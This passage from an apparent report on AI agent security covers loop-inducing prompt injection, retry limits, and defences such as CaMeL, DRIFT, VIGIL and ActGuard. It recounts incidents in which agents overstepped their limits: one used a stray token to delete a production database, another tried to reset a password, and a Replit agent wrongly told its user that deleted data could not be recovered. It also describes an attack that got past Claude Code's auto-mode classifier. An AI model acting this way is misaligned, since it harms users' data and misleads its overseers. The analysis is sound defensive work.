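The data in the LoopTrap paper show long delays, although the paper describes the result as unbounded computation. In one example, the agent was asked which two capitals in a group of Southeast Asian countries are furthest apart. With a generic text, it finished in 7 steps, close to its usual 6. LoopTrap's text divided the question into four phases, and the agent took 24 steps to reach the same answer. It spent most of them searching six websites for a table of distances before calculating the distances itself. The tools were simulated, and none of the pages returned the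 table, so the agent might have finished sooner on the real web. However, the largest increase in any test was 25-fold, and the tests limited the number of steps, so an endless loop would have looked finite.

In another example, the agent had to find a baseball player's number of at-bats. It found the right number in its first few steps, then used most of the remaining steps in its ten-step run to check game records. The user would have lost nothing if the agent had stopped early.

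The type of task also mattered. A false claim of authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on maths questions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to maths answers being easier to check, while a historical question always has another source to read. The comparison is rough because there were only about eight tasks of each type.

Agents also over-check their work even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's internal users found that Opus 5 sometimes kept reconsidering its answer and repeating checks it had already done, especially when set to work harder. Developers therefore have a reason to limit loops apart from security.

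### Limits on attempts, time and cost

The simplest limit is a maximum number of tries. The same formula gives its effect on legitimate work, with p as the chance that a legitimate step succeeds on each try. The table compares three such steps with an injection that has a 3% chance of succeeding on each try. The injection column assumes that the agent reads the attacker's text on every try and uses all its tries, so it shows the highest risk.

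| Maximum tries | Step that works 70% of the time | Step that works 30% of the time | Step that works 10% of the time | Injection with a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 27% | 9% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 83% | 41% | 14% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97% | 65% | 26% |

Three tries are enough for a fairly reliable step. Raising the limit from three to ten mostly helps steps that usually fail, and it roughly triples the exposure to the injection. Some legitimate tasks need the extra tries, though. With a limit of three, at least two of the household tasks in Dixit and colleagues' Reflexion logs would have failed, because they took seven and eight attempts.

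Retries are not independent even when no attacker is involved. A busy server may recover in a minute, but a program with a missing package will fail the same way every time. The retry limit can therefore depend on the error, with more tries allowed after a timeout than after a refused permission. However, a malicious tool can report whichever error allows the most tries, so there also has to be an overall limit that stays the same whatever the error.

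A limit on steps is hard to set because legitimate tasks vary so much in length. A limit of 30 would not have stopped the 24-step search for capitals, while a limit of 12 would have stopped it but would also stop any legitimate question that needs 13 steps. In the InitAnchor tests by Zang and colleagues, agents averaged about five rounds under attack and four without, so no limit on rounds could have separated attacked runs from normal ones. The agent's behavior at the limit matters more than the exact number. If the agent returns its best answer so far, or asks the user whether to continue, a limit that is too low causes a delay instead of a failure.

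A limit on tokens catches overuse that a limit on steps can miss. LoopTrap increased tokens slightly more than steps, and a single step can use a great many tokens if it starts other agents. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which one agent spreads a repetitive task to several others. If each agent has its own budget, the total grows with the number of agents, so the whole team needs to share one. If different users shared a budget, however, an attacker could exhaust it for everyone. Time limits protect against tools that never reply, but also cut off legitimate jobs such as a long software build.

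The software can also stop the task at the first alarm. Suppose a monitor catches one in five injections before they do harm, and each injection it misses has a 3% chance of success. If the monitor only blocks the attempts it catches, the attacker's chance of success is 22% after ten attempts and 91% after a hundred. If the first alarm ends the task, the chance never exceeds 11%, because the agent will probably have been stopped before an attack succeeds. However, false alarms would also stop legitimate tasks, especially long ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the software would wrongly stop about 39% of 50-step tasks. These calculations assume that each check is independent, but a real monitor's errors are often correlated.

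### Detecting repeated states

Software can compare each action and its result with earlier ones and stop the agent when they keep repeating, as Reflexion's hand-written rule did in ALFWorld. Such a rule would catch the crude attack from 2024 without stopping long tasks that are still making progress.

A check for exact repeats would have missed much of LoopTrap's effect, because the agent searching for capitals kept visiting new pages and changing its queries. An attacker who runs a tool can also avoid an exact match by adding a new reference number to every error. A looser test could check whether the last few steps produced any new information, but this usually requires a model to judge, and that model would have to read the same outside text.

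Repetition is also a normal part of some tasks. An agent waiting for a file to upload may check its status 20 times and get the same answer 19 times. The software can allow for this by treating waiting as a separate kind of action with its own time limit. The agent then doesn't need to call the model for every check.

### Deciding when the task is done

LoopTrap works because the agent decides when to stop using text that the attacker may have written. Xu and colleagues find three kinds of completion test in current systems. In the first, the software asks the model whether the task is done. In the second, the software assumes the task is done when the model gives a final answer or stops calling tools. Both depend on how the model interprets everything in its context, and most working systems use one of them. The third uses an outside check, such as a software test or a person's approval.

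A check that outsiders cannot influence has to come from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside material. In the price file task, the software could end the task once the mail tool confirms that one message with a summary has been sent to the manager. The supplier's note could still affect the summary, but it could not add a fourth round of verification after the email was sent. The rule would also prevent the agent from sending the summary twice by mistake.

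A rule that ends a research task at the first answer in the right format would defeat LoopTrap, but it would also keep the agent from rechecking its answers and catching mistakes in legitimate tasks. One compromise is to let the user or developer fix the amount of checking in advance, for example at two independent sources for each number. A web page claiming that experts use ten sources would then not make the agent check more. However, the agent would check too little on some hard questions and too much on easy ones.

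Many tasks have no such check, because nobody can say beforehand what a complete literature search or a good design would contain. Outsiders can also influence some checks that look objective. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the test the agent had to fix depended on the attacker's service. The attacker could keep that test failing indefinitely without sending the agent any text, and only a limit on tries, time or cost would end the loop.

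Xu and colleagues suggest having an isolated component check the agent's progress against objective criteria before letting the agent continue, and giving less weight to outside sources' claims about progress. They did not test either idea or measure how many legitimate tasks it would end early.

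## Documented cases of harmful recovery

Most of the harm described so far happened in experiments designed to produce it. Agents have also done damage without an attacker, while trying to get past ordinary obstacles such as a failed login. People who built, owned or tested the systems reported the four cases below. Three were accidents, and the fourth was a security researcher's test of a commercial product.

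### A failed login

Fourney and colleagues ran Magentic-One, their team of agents led by an orchestrator, on mock websites during development. A configuration mistake prevented the agents from logging in to one of the sites. The agents kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then they tried to reset the account's password.

Repeating the login could not correct the configuration. A password reset might have let the agents in, but on a real site it would also have locked out anyone still using the old password. A limit on retries would have prevented the suspension but not the reset, because that was a new kind of action. A browser and access to the account were enough for the agents to attempt both the repeated logins and the reset. The only harm was a suspended test account, because the researchers had confined the agents to isolated containers and mock sites.

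Some of the same agents noticed that a mock forum was not Reddit and tried to reach the real site, but network restrictions stopped them. In a few cases, agents tried to recruit people to help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or, once, drafting a freedom of information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stepped in. When the researchers removed the agent that reads files, the others looked for an online PDF viewer. This workaround is reasonable for a public document, but it could mean uploading a confidential one to a third-party server.

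Those agents ran mainly on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In most cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Wrong advice about a deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted a production database containing live data.

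It is unclear what problem, if any, the agent was trying to solve, so the deletion can't be counted as a recovery step. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent to explain, but an agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence.

The aftermath is better documented. With the data missing, the obvious remedy was a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state. The agent told Lemkin that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In messages that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin later wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible.

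The agent could have checked whether a rollback would restore the data. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The same passage described rollback as affecting the development environment, where programmers build and test, so it may not have been obvious that rollback also covered the live data. That uncertainty was a reason to try the rollback or ask Replit rather than declare the data lost.

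No attacker was involved. The agent had too much authority when it deleted the data, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development should never have been able to do so. The agent needed no authority to give the bad advice, which could cause harm only if Lemkin believed it and lost data he could have recovered.

### A credential mismatch

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

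1. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing.
2. It found that some login credentials did not match.
3. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.
4. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
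5. It used the token to send Railway one request, which deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the main facts for the hosting company, Railway. The agent found the token on the user's machine, and the token gave access to everything in the account. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately.

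A token for managing domains could delete a company's data, and the two accounts differ on who was to blame. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists token types with narrower permissions, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both writers have an interest in the dispute, since Crane wants the vendors to accept blame and Railway's post also promotes its newer tools for agents.

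Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also kept backups off-site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than it first appeared, although the deletion disrupted the businesses in the meantime.

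Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its safety rules. This account fits the events, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation. Models can write a plausible reason for a failure without knowing the real one, as in Dixit and colleagues' Reflexion logs. The rule the agent quoted was about git, the software that tracks versions of code, and did not mention databases. The token and the deletion request are better evidence of what went wrong.

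The agent's error was to choose a destructive repair for a minor fault, and a single request caused all the damage. The case therefore does not support Abdelwahab's further claim that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, sometimes making things worse, when a person would stop and ask for help. That claim may still be true in general.

### A blocked cleanup

The last case involved a simulated attacker. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a test of Anthropic's coding agent in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (published as wunderwuzzi, 2026). In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). The agent could run commands and download files if the classifier approved.

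Rehberger built a website for the test and asked the agent to summarise it. The site returned an unsupported-format error to the agent's usual web-reading tool. The error contained no instructions, but the agent switched to a command-line download by itself. It received an archive of encoded records and a program for decoding them.

The agent sensibly refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder. It then ran the decoder from inside the folder that held the attacker's files, so Python loaded one of those files in place of a standard module and ran the attacker's code. The attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, in what Rehberger calls a small sample.

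Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, first discussed this as prompt injection but later accepted a reader's correction. The agent had not followed any malicious instructions. It had recovered in two reasonable-looking steps, first from the error and then from the lack of a safe decoder, in an environment the attacker had set up. A filter might find the instruction that laboratory attacks put in an error message, but this error contained no instruction.

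A second failure occurred in a few runs. Willison quotes Rehberger's report that the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but the classifier rejected the command, even though it had allowed the steps that started the program. The program could keep running, though it harmed nobody because it was on a researcher's machine.

A command that stops a running program might stop malicious code, or it might shut down a database that a business depends on. A classifier can distinguish the two only if it has information about what the program is. Caution about such commands is reasonable as a general policy, and a check of this kind might have saved PocketOS's data. But when malicious code is already running, waiting can allow it to do more damage.

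According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer method or asking the user. If it can't make progress, the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A single blocked cleanup command would therefore not automatically alert a person. That delay matters little when the agent is trying to install a package, but malicious code could finish running before anyone intervenes.

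Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a breach of a security guarantee. The company held that the classifier is a best-effort measure and that real protection comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

### Diagnosis, authority and hostile input

The cases have three kinds of cause, often combined. The table lists the two stages of the Replit and Rehberger cases separately because the stages have different causes.

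| Case | Mistaken diagnosis | Authority | Hostile input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One login | Treated a lasting fault as one that another try might fix | Small, because the sites were mock ones | No |
| Replit, deletion | Unclear | Excessive: an agent in development could delete live data | No |
| Replit, advice on rollback | Declared recoverable data lost | None needed | No |
| PocketOS | Chose deletion to fix a credential mismatch | Excessive: a token for web domains could delete live data | No |
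| Rehberger, decoder | Ran its own code among untrusted files | Excessive for summarising a website | Yes |
| Rehberger, cleanup | The agent was right, and the classifier wrong | Too little to stop the malicious program | Yes |

A mistaken diagnosis did little damage when the agent had little authority. The Magentic-One agents and the PocketOS agent both responded to an authentication problem with a drastic step that nobody had requested. The Magentic-One agents lost access to a test account, while the PocketOS agent took a company's data offline for days. Nothing suggests that the PocketOS agent reasoned worse, and it ran on a much newer model, but it had access to a token that worked on live systems.

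Either a token with narrower permissions or a correct diagnosis would have prevented the deletion, so neither the token's authority nor the misdiagnosis was the sole cause. The authority is easier to establish in advance, however, because someone can list what a token permits before the agent starts work but can't list every mistaken repair the agent might attempt.

Limiting the Replit agent's authority would not have prevented its advice, because the agent only had to write a sentence. In the cleanup case, the agent needed more authority, at least over the program it had just started. A single rule against destructive commands would probably have protected PocketOS but left Rehberger's malicious program running.

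Only Rehberger's test involved hostile input, but the accidents are still relevant to attacks. Someone who runs a website or service can make a login fail or a credential stop matching. If an agent sometimes responds to such a fault by deleting data, an attacker may not need to supply a harmful instruction. This is an inference, since nobody caused the PocketOS mismatch on purpose. An attacker would also have had little control over which repair the agent chose, so causing such a fault would be a poor way to steal a particular file, but it might suit someone who only wanted to cause disruption.

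Written prohibitions did not prevent either deletion. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, and Crane's project had its own safety rules in addition to Cursor's. These two failures do not show that such rules are useless, because there is no incident to report when a rule works.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

Crane lists several earlier accidents with Cursor and concludes that "the pattern is clear." The list shows that the PocketOS deletion was not the only one of its kind, but it doesn't show how often agents destroy data. Estimating that rate also requires counting how often agents met a similar obstacle, including the times they stopped, asked the user or fixed the problem harmlessly.

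Publicity also distorts the numerator. A founder who loses a production database has good reason to write about it, while a user whose agent resets a password unnecessarily may not notice. Companies may settle other cases privately. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures and omit many minor ones, so even a complete collection of them would not give a reliable total.

An organisation that keeps complete records can document such cases better, though not easily. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's own transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude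 reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The first search found one incident per 47,000 transcripts and the last found one per 120 million, almost entirely because the last search covered far more transcripts. The first covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, while the last included many runs in which such an incident was far less likely. Someone deciding whether to connect an agent to a live database would need an even narrower figure, for runs with similar access and obstacles.

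Rehberger's 60% to 80% success rate is for one attack that Rehberger had developed until it worked. Rates from small samples are also imprecise. If an attack succeeded in eight of ten runs, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

By contrast, Willison quotes an evaluation in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, including Opus 5. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation from a company called Trajectory Labs, and it covered 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times.

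The two results are compatible because the evaluation tested auto mode against a fixed set of attacks, and Rehberger found a successful one outside that set. The 72 scenarios were not a random sample of all possible attacks, and a determined attacker does not choose at random either. Even with a random sample of that size, zero successful attacks would be consistent with about 4% of all possible attacks working.

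Four cases also cannot show which cause is most common. Three had no attacker, but that reflects which cases have usable first-hand accounts. An accidental deletion is obvious to its victim, who can often trace the steps that led to it, but a successful attacker may hide the evidence or leave the task looking as if it went well.

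## Fixing the plan in advance or checking each revision

In most of these cases, an agent chose a new course of action after something unexpected happened. One way to restrict that choice is to fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted material, so that nothing it reads later can change the steps. Another is to let the agent revise its plan but check each revision before the agent acts on it. Fixing the plan gives stronger protection, but it often leaves the agent unable to recover from ordinary errors.

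### A plan written as a program

The best-known design with a fixed plan is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python (Tallam and Miller, *Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). Its quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has to return its answers in a set format.

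In Willison's example, the agent has to remind Bob about a meeting. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder there. The quarantined model can return only text in the format of an email address. A malicious email could make it return the wrong address, but could not add a step to the program.

CaMeL deals with wrong addresses by tracking where each value came from. The email is untrusted, so the address found in it is too. Before each tool call, the software that runs the program applies a rule for that tool. These rules always allow fetching an email, but allow sending one only under certain conditions.

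*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this tracking. Its central guarantee is that changes to untrusted data can't influence any value the system treats as trusted. The drawback is that the untrusted label spreads. If a program combines a trusted subject line with an untrusted address in one outgoing message, the whole message counts as untrusted.

In the price-file example, the program would take the manager's address from the user's request, so the supplier could not redirect the summary but could still put false prices in it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent plans to find a company report and email a summary to the chief executive. The agent follows the plan exactly, but the chief executive receives the attacker's text. InitAnchor also distorts evidence without adding steps, which is why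 it still succeeded against CaMeL in about half of cases.

### When the program fails

Suppose the price file does not open. The program can continue only if the privileged model anticipated this and wrote a branch for it, such as a conversion step. Otherwise, the program has to be changed. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL can repair its code and try again, sometimes repeatedly.

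To repair a failed program, the planner needs some information about what went wrong. The software that runs the program can safely report which line failed. But an outsider may have written the text of a tool's error message, and a model that used it to rewrite the program would be planning from untrusted text. Keeping the plan free of outside influence therefore means withholding that text from the planner, including any useful advice in it.

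Even a report with no text conveys information. Tallam and Miller point out that if an error occurs only when a secret value meets some condition, seeing whether the error occurs reveals one bit of the secret. They suggest having the program handle success and failure the same way, so that an observer cannot tell them apart.

A fixed plan prevents more work when the work is less predictable. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of about 38% with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, compared with 64% for an undefended agent. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent has to respond to what it finds. Some of those tasks require following legitimate instructions from other people, which a fixed plan can't include before the agent has read them. The models in that test were fairly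 weak, and a stronger one might write programs with more useful branches.

### Letting the planner hear about failures

Del Rosario and colleagues place CaMeL's approach in a wider family they call plan-then-execute, in which a planner writes all the steps and an executor carries them out. The executor can be a simple loop, a small model or a full ReAct agent. Some designs add a verifier that checks the plan before work starts, preferably with a different model or prompt so that it does not repeat the planner's mistakes.

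They recommend adding a replanning loop for tasks that may go wrong. After a failure, the planner reconsiders the whole plan and may choose another tool or change the later steps, whereas a ReAct agent can get stuck repeating the failed call. But if the planner reads the failed tool's output before revising, only the first plan was free of outside influence. An executor that is a ReAct agent has a similar problem within each step, because it reads a result before deciding what to do next.

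A system can also check a flexible agent against a fixed plan. In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner receives only the user's request and the tool definitions, and lists the actions the task needs. The software then compares every action the agent attempts with that list. A second check allows for harmless differences, such as "lastweek" in place of "last_week". The planner never reads web pages or error messages, but a dishonest toolmaker could still influence it through the tool definitions.

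Kaer, by Mallick and colleagues, offers a middle course for teams of agents. When a step fails, the planner receives only causes from a list of 13, such as a temporary fault, refused access or a missing input. The failed agent can report 12 of these, and the software records the 13th when an agent does not reply in time. Even if the agent reports several causes at once, it makes at most 12 yes-or-no choices per failure. It can use them to suggest that another agent should take over, but not to dictate a command.

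The planner can then change the plan in only seven ways. It can:

- run a step again;
- rewrite its instructions;
- change its permissions;
- give it to another agent;
- add a step;
- remove one;
- change which earlier results a step receives.

Completed steps stay as they are. Software rejects the new plan if any step uses a capability the user did not authorise or sends its output to an agent that should not receive it.

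The table compares this with a version in which the failed agent explains the problem in its own words. Everything else is the same.

| Model | Listed causes: attacks succeeded / tasks completed | Free text: attacks succeeded / tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 8% / 64% | 24% / 74% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 12% / 66% | 24% / 60% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 20% / 41% | 28% / 51% |

The list of causes made attacks less successful on every model. Its effect on ordinary work is less certain. Completion fell by 10 points on two models and rose by 6 on the third, but chance could explain differences of this size with 70 runs per figure. Which tasks Kaer solved is better evidence. On both GPT models, it reliably solved the same 8 of the 14, and most of the others depended on a fact an agent found along the way, such as which web page held a revenue figure. The list has an entry for missing information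 but no way to state where the information is.

Undefended Magentic-One finished more tasks than Kaer on every model because its planner reads everything. Hidden error text explains only part of that gap. Kaer also misses wrong answers that agents report as successes, because it replans only when an agent reports failure.

### DRIFT: a plan with permitted exceptions

DRIFT starts with a fixed plan but allows exceptions. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model lists the tools the task should need, in order, and the values each should receive. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a booking from London to New York uses the right tool but fails the check on its values.

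When the agent tries to use a tool that is not next in the plan, DRIFT always allows it if the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or affects other people, such as by sending email, a model judges whether the step fits the user's request. DRIFT adds the step to the plan if it fits and otherwise asks the user. Li and colleagues counted asking the user as a refusal in their tests. Before tool results enter the agent's record, another model removes any instructions in them that conflict with the user's request.

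They added the parts one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent in AgentDojo, so the results show the downside of letting the agent revise its plan.

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan with exceptions | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Exceptions and removal of instructions | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

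Without an attack, fixing the plan lowered task completion by 20 points, and allowing the exceptions restored 15 of them. The exceptions also raised attack success by about 3 points, but removing instructions lowered it by more than that. With a fixed plan, completion fell sharply on tasks that needed three or more steps. Most AgentDojo tasks are short, so recovery probably matters more in longer work than this table suggests.

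In the price-file example, DRIFT would let the agent read the supplier's note without a check. Converting the file creates a new one, so a model would have to approve that step, which clearly serves the user's request. If a dishonest note recommended uploading the file to the supplier's conversion site, that would also appear to serve the request, because the file did fail to open. The model that removes conflicting instructions might leave this one in, because it doesn't conflict with anything the user said.

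### VIGIL: following a false error

VIGIL, by Lin and colleagues, is meant to defend against attackers who control a tool. It treats tool descriptions and error messages as untrusted, along with web pages and emails. In the false-error example from their SIREN benchmark, the user wants an invoice paid, but the file-reading tool reports that exact amounts are blocked and supplies the attacker's account and amount. VIGIL's design should handle this as follows.

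1. Before any tool runs, a model reads only the user's request and divides it into single steps: read the amount, pay it, report back. It records which kinds of operation each step may use and sets constraints for the whole task, such as that the payment must match the invoice.
2. When text arrives from a tool, a second model rewrites it to keep the facts and drop commands, claims of urgency and suggested values. The order to use the attacker's account should disappear here.
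3. A third model proposes several ways to continue, without carrying any of them out. One candidate might pay the amount in the notice, if any trace of it remains. Another might read the invoice with a different tool. The software records what kind of operation each candidate involves and where information would go.
4. A verifier checks each candidate twice. It first compares the candidate with the constraints, which the payment fails because its amount did not come from the invoice. It then asks whether the candidate is a necessary step toward what the user wanted. The second file reader passes both checks.
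5. If the verifier rejects a candidate, the agent goes back and tries another. Candidates that pass go into a memory for later use.

A false error can pass a check that tests only for relevance, but VIGIL sets the constraints before the error arrives, so the error can't change which payment counts as correct.

Removing commands could also hinder recovery from genuine errors. The model is instructed to delete any sentence that reports an error, claims that something is locked or unavailable, or suggests an alternative, and to delete when in doubt. These rules are written mainly for tool descriptions, where such sentences seldom belong. If VIGIL also applies them to genuine error messages, which contain little else, the agent may learn that a tool failed but lose the explanation and the suggested fix.

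### What the defences did with false errors

The table gives the results for SIREN's 150 error-message cases on Qwen3-max. The last column is for ordinary tasks without an attack.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Task completed and attack failed | Neither | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 13.3% | 19.3% | 79.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 46.8% |
| DRIFT | 13.3% | 10.0% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
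| VIGIL | 3.3% | 14.7% | 82.0% | 74.5% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 3 of the 150 tasks. VIGIL had the best completion rate, but it safely finished the user's task in only about 15% of cases, or 22 tasks compared with 20 for the undefended agent. Most of the runs that VIGIL protected from the attacker therefore ended with the task unfinished, although for a payment that is better than sending money to the wrong account.

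On Gemini-2.5-pro, CaMeL again stopped every attack but completed only 2 tasks. DRIFT completed 21 tasks with an attack success rate of 4.0%, and VIGIL completed 19 with a rate of 2.7%, so the two are too close to rank on that model. On Qwen3-max, 5 attacks succeeded against VIGIL and 20 against DRIFT, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. VIGIL also completed 22 tasks to DRIFT's 15, but that lead could more easily be chance.

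It is hard to tell how far these completion rates fall short of what is possible, because even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. To recover from a malicious file reader, an agent needs another tool that reads the file, and it has to find that tool in SIREN's large collection. But VIGIL and DRIFT each completed about 75% of tasks on Qwen3-max when no one was attacking, so both could do much of this work.

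Although no error-based attacks succeeded against CaMeL, other attacks by dishonest tools did. Attacks in SIREN's "explicit directive" category, which put a false rule in a tool's description, succeeded about 45% of the time on both models. The planner reads those descriptions before it writes the program, so CaMeL locks in a plan that is already wrong.

Return-value attacks succeeded against CaMeL in 30.5% of cases on Qwen3-max and 33.1% on Gemini-2.5-pro. This is puzzling because a program written before the tool runs should resist an order in the tool's output at least as well when the output is labelled a result as when it is labelled an error. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their adaptation of CaMeL to the benchmark may have let some returned text reach the planner, in which case the figures are weak evidence about the original design.

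### What each part of VIGIL contributes

Lin and colleagues also removed VIGIL's parts one at a time and measured the results with Qwen3-max across all five kinds of attack in SIREN, not just false errors.

| Version | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGIL | 8.1% | 27.5% |
| Without constraints from the request | 15.3% | 21.6% |
| Without removal of commands | 24.2% | 18.6% |
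| Without several candidate plans | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Without the verifier | 45.1% | 13.8% |

Considering several candidates made almost no difference to security, but it tripled the share of tasks completed safely. An agent with only one candidate has no alternative to try when the verifier rejects it. The verifier mattered most for security. Without it, the agent generated alternatives, but nothing stopped it from acting on a bad one.

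Removing commands improved both figures, so losing any useful text along with them did less harm than the commands would have done. That may not hold in a system where most errors are genuine. In SIREN's runs without an attack, which include random failures, VIGIL lowered completion by only 5 points on Qwen3-max. On Gemini-2.5-pro, it lowered completion from 65.3% to 40.8%, a drop Lin and colleagues attribute to a cautious verifier.

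The same researchers designed VIGIL and the SIREN benchmark, so VIGIL may be better suited to SIREN's attacks than to those it would meet elsewhere. Many of SIREN's attacks use obvious signs of authority, such as mandatory rules and system alerts, which VIGIL's instructions list for deletion. A politely worded diagnosis, like the ones that worked in the experiments on shared software projects and server logs, might get through more often.

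Language models also do the rewriting and both checks. VIGIL has no guarantee like CaMeL's that untrusted text can't affect a trusted decision. An attacker who knows the design could write text meant to survive the rewriting or mislead the verifier.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fixed constraints work poorly for open-ended tasks. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the user's instruction specifies almost nothing about the right steps. The constraints must then be either so loose that they allow many harmful actions or so strict that they block the task.

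Trying several plans takes time, which the memory of approved plans is meant to reduce. Over 100 tasks in a row, the overhead of checking levelled off, even with 3,074 tools. But a remembered approval is reliable only if the tool keeps behaving as it did when it was approved. In the shared-project experiments, the malicious service behaved normally until a chosen request failed, and a tool could likewise behave normally until it was approved and then attack.

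### Finding the text that changed the action

ActGuard, by Wang and colleagues, drops the full plan. Each time the agent acts, it also predicts one to three tools it may need next. If its next action uses a tool outside that set, ActGuard searches for the passage that redirected the agent.

The method temporarily hides one passage s at a time and measures how the probabilities of two tools change. One is the tool the agent chose, and the other is the most likely of the tools it had predicted. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the tools' names, the score is:

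Δ(s) = [log P(chosen) − log P(chosen, s hidden)] − [log P(predicted) − log P(predicted, s hidden)]

Suppose hiding a passage lowers the log-probability of the chosen tool by 2 and raises that of the predicted tool by 1. The score is then 2 − (−1) = 3. A score above zero means the passage favoured the chosen tool over the predicted one, so ActGuard has another model check the passage for an injection. If that model finds one, ActGuard hides the passage and has the agent choose again, at most twice per action.

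An agent may call the right tool with the wrong values, so ActGuard also searches earlier tool results for the values in each action, such as an address or a command. Without this second search, attack success on one group of tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

Wang and colleagues argue against fixing the whole plan because an agent's next tool is easier to predict than its full plan. Predictions of the next tool were right 59% to 72% of the time without an attack, while full plans matched what the agent went on to do in only 10% to 16% of cases. Most of that difference comes from the length of the plans. If each step is predictable 66% of the time, a five-step plan will be right about 13% of the time (0.66⁵), even if the planner is equally good at every step. A defence that relies on the full plan would still be relying on a prediction that is usually wrong.

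The score can't distinguish a harmful change of plan from a helpful one. A legitimate message that a file needs converting also raises the probability of an unexpected tool call, as it should. The model that judges the passage makes the decision. In that role, GPT-5-mini flagged 97% of the injected passages, and about one in eight of the passages it flagged was harmless.

In one comparison on AgentDyn, 2.1% of attacks succeeded with ActGuard and 3.6% with DRIFT. Under attack, the agent completed 47.5% of tasks with ActGuard, 19.1% with DRIFT and 35.4% with no defence. Tasks took an average of 106 seconds with ActGuard, 237 with DRIFT, 212 with CaMeL and 54 with no defence.

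The researchers also repeated the attack text many times to try to overwhelm the search. Attack success did not rise, but the agent completed fewer tasks because it used up its allowed attempts on checks and new choices. They do not regard this as a successful attack, though it would be one for an attacker who only wants to keep the agent from finishing.

### Checking where values come from

Another design leaves the agent's route completely open. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, fix only the permitted sources of sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment or the address on an email. Before the task begins, a model reads the user's request and selects a rule for each such value. The rule may require that the value appear in:

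- the user's request or account identity;
- a message from a sender the user named, whose identity the email system has verified;
- the user's own protected records, such as past orders.

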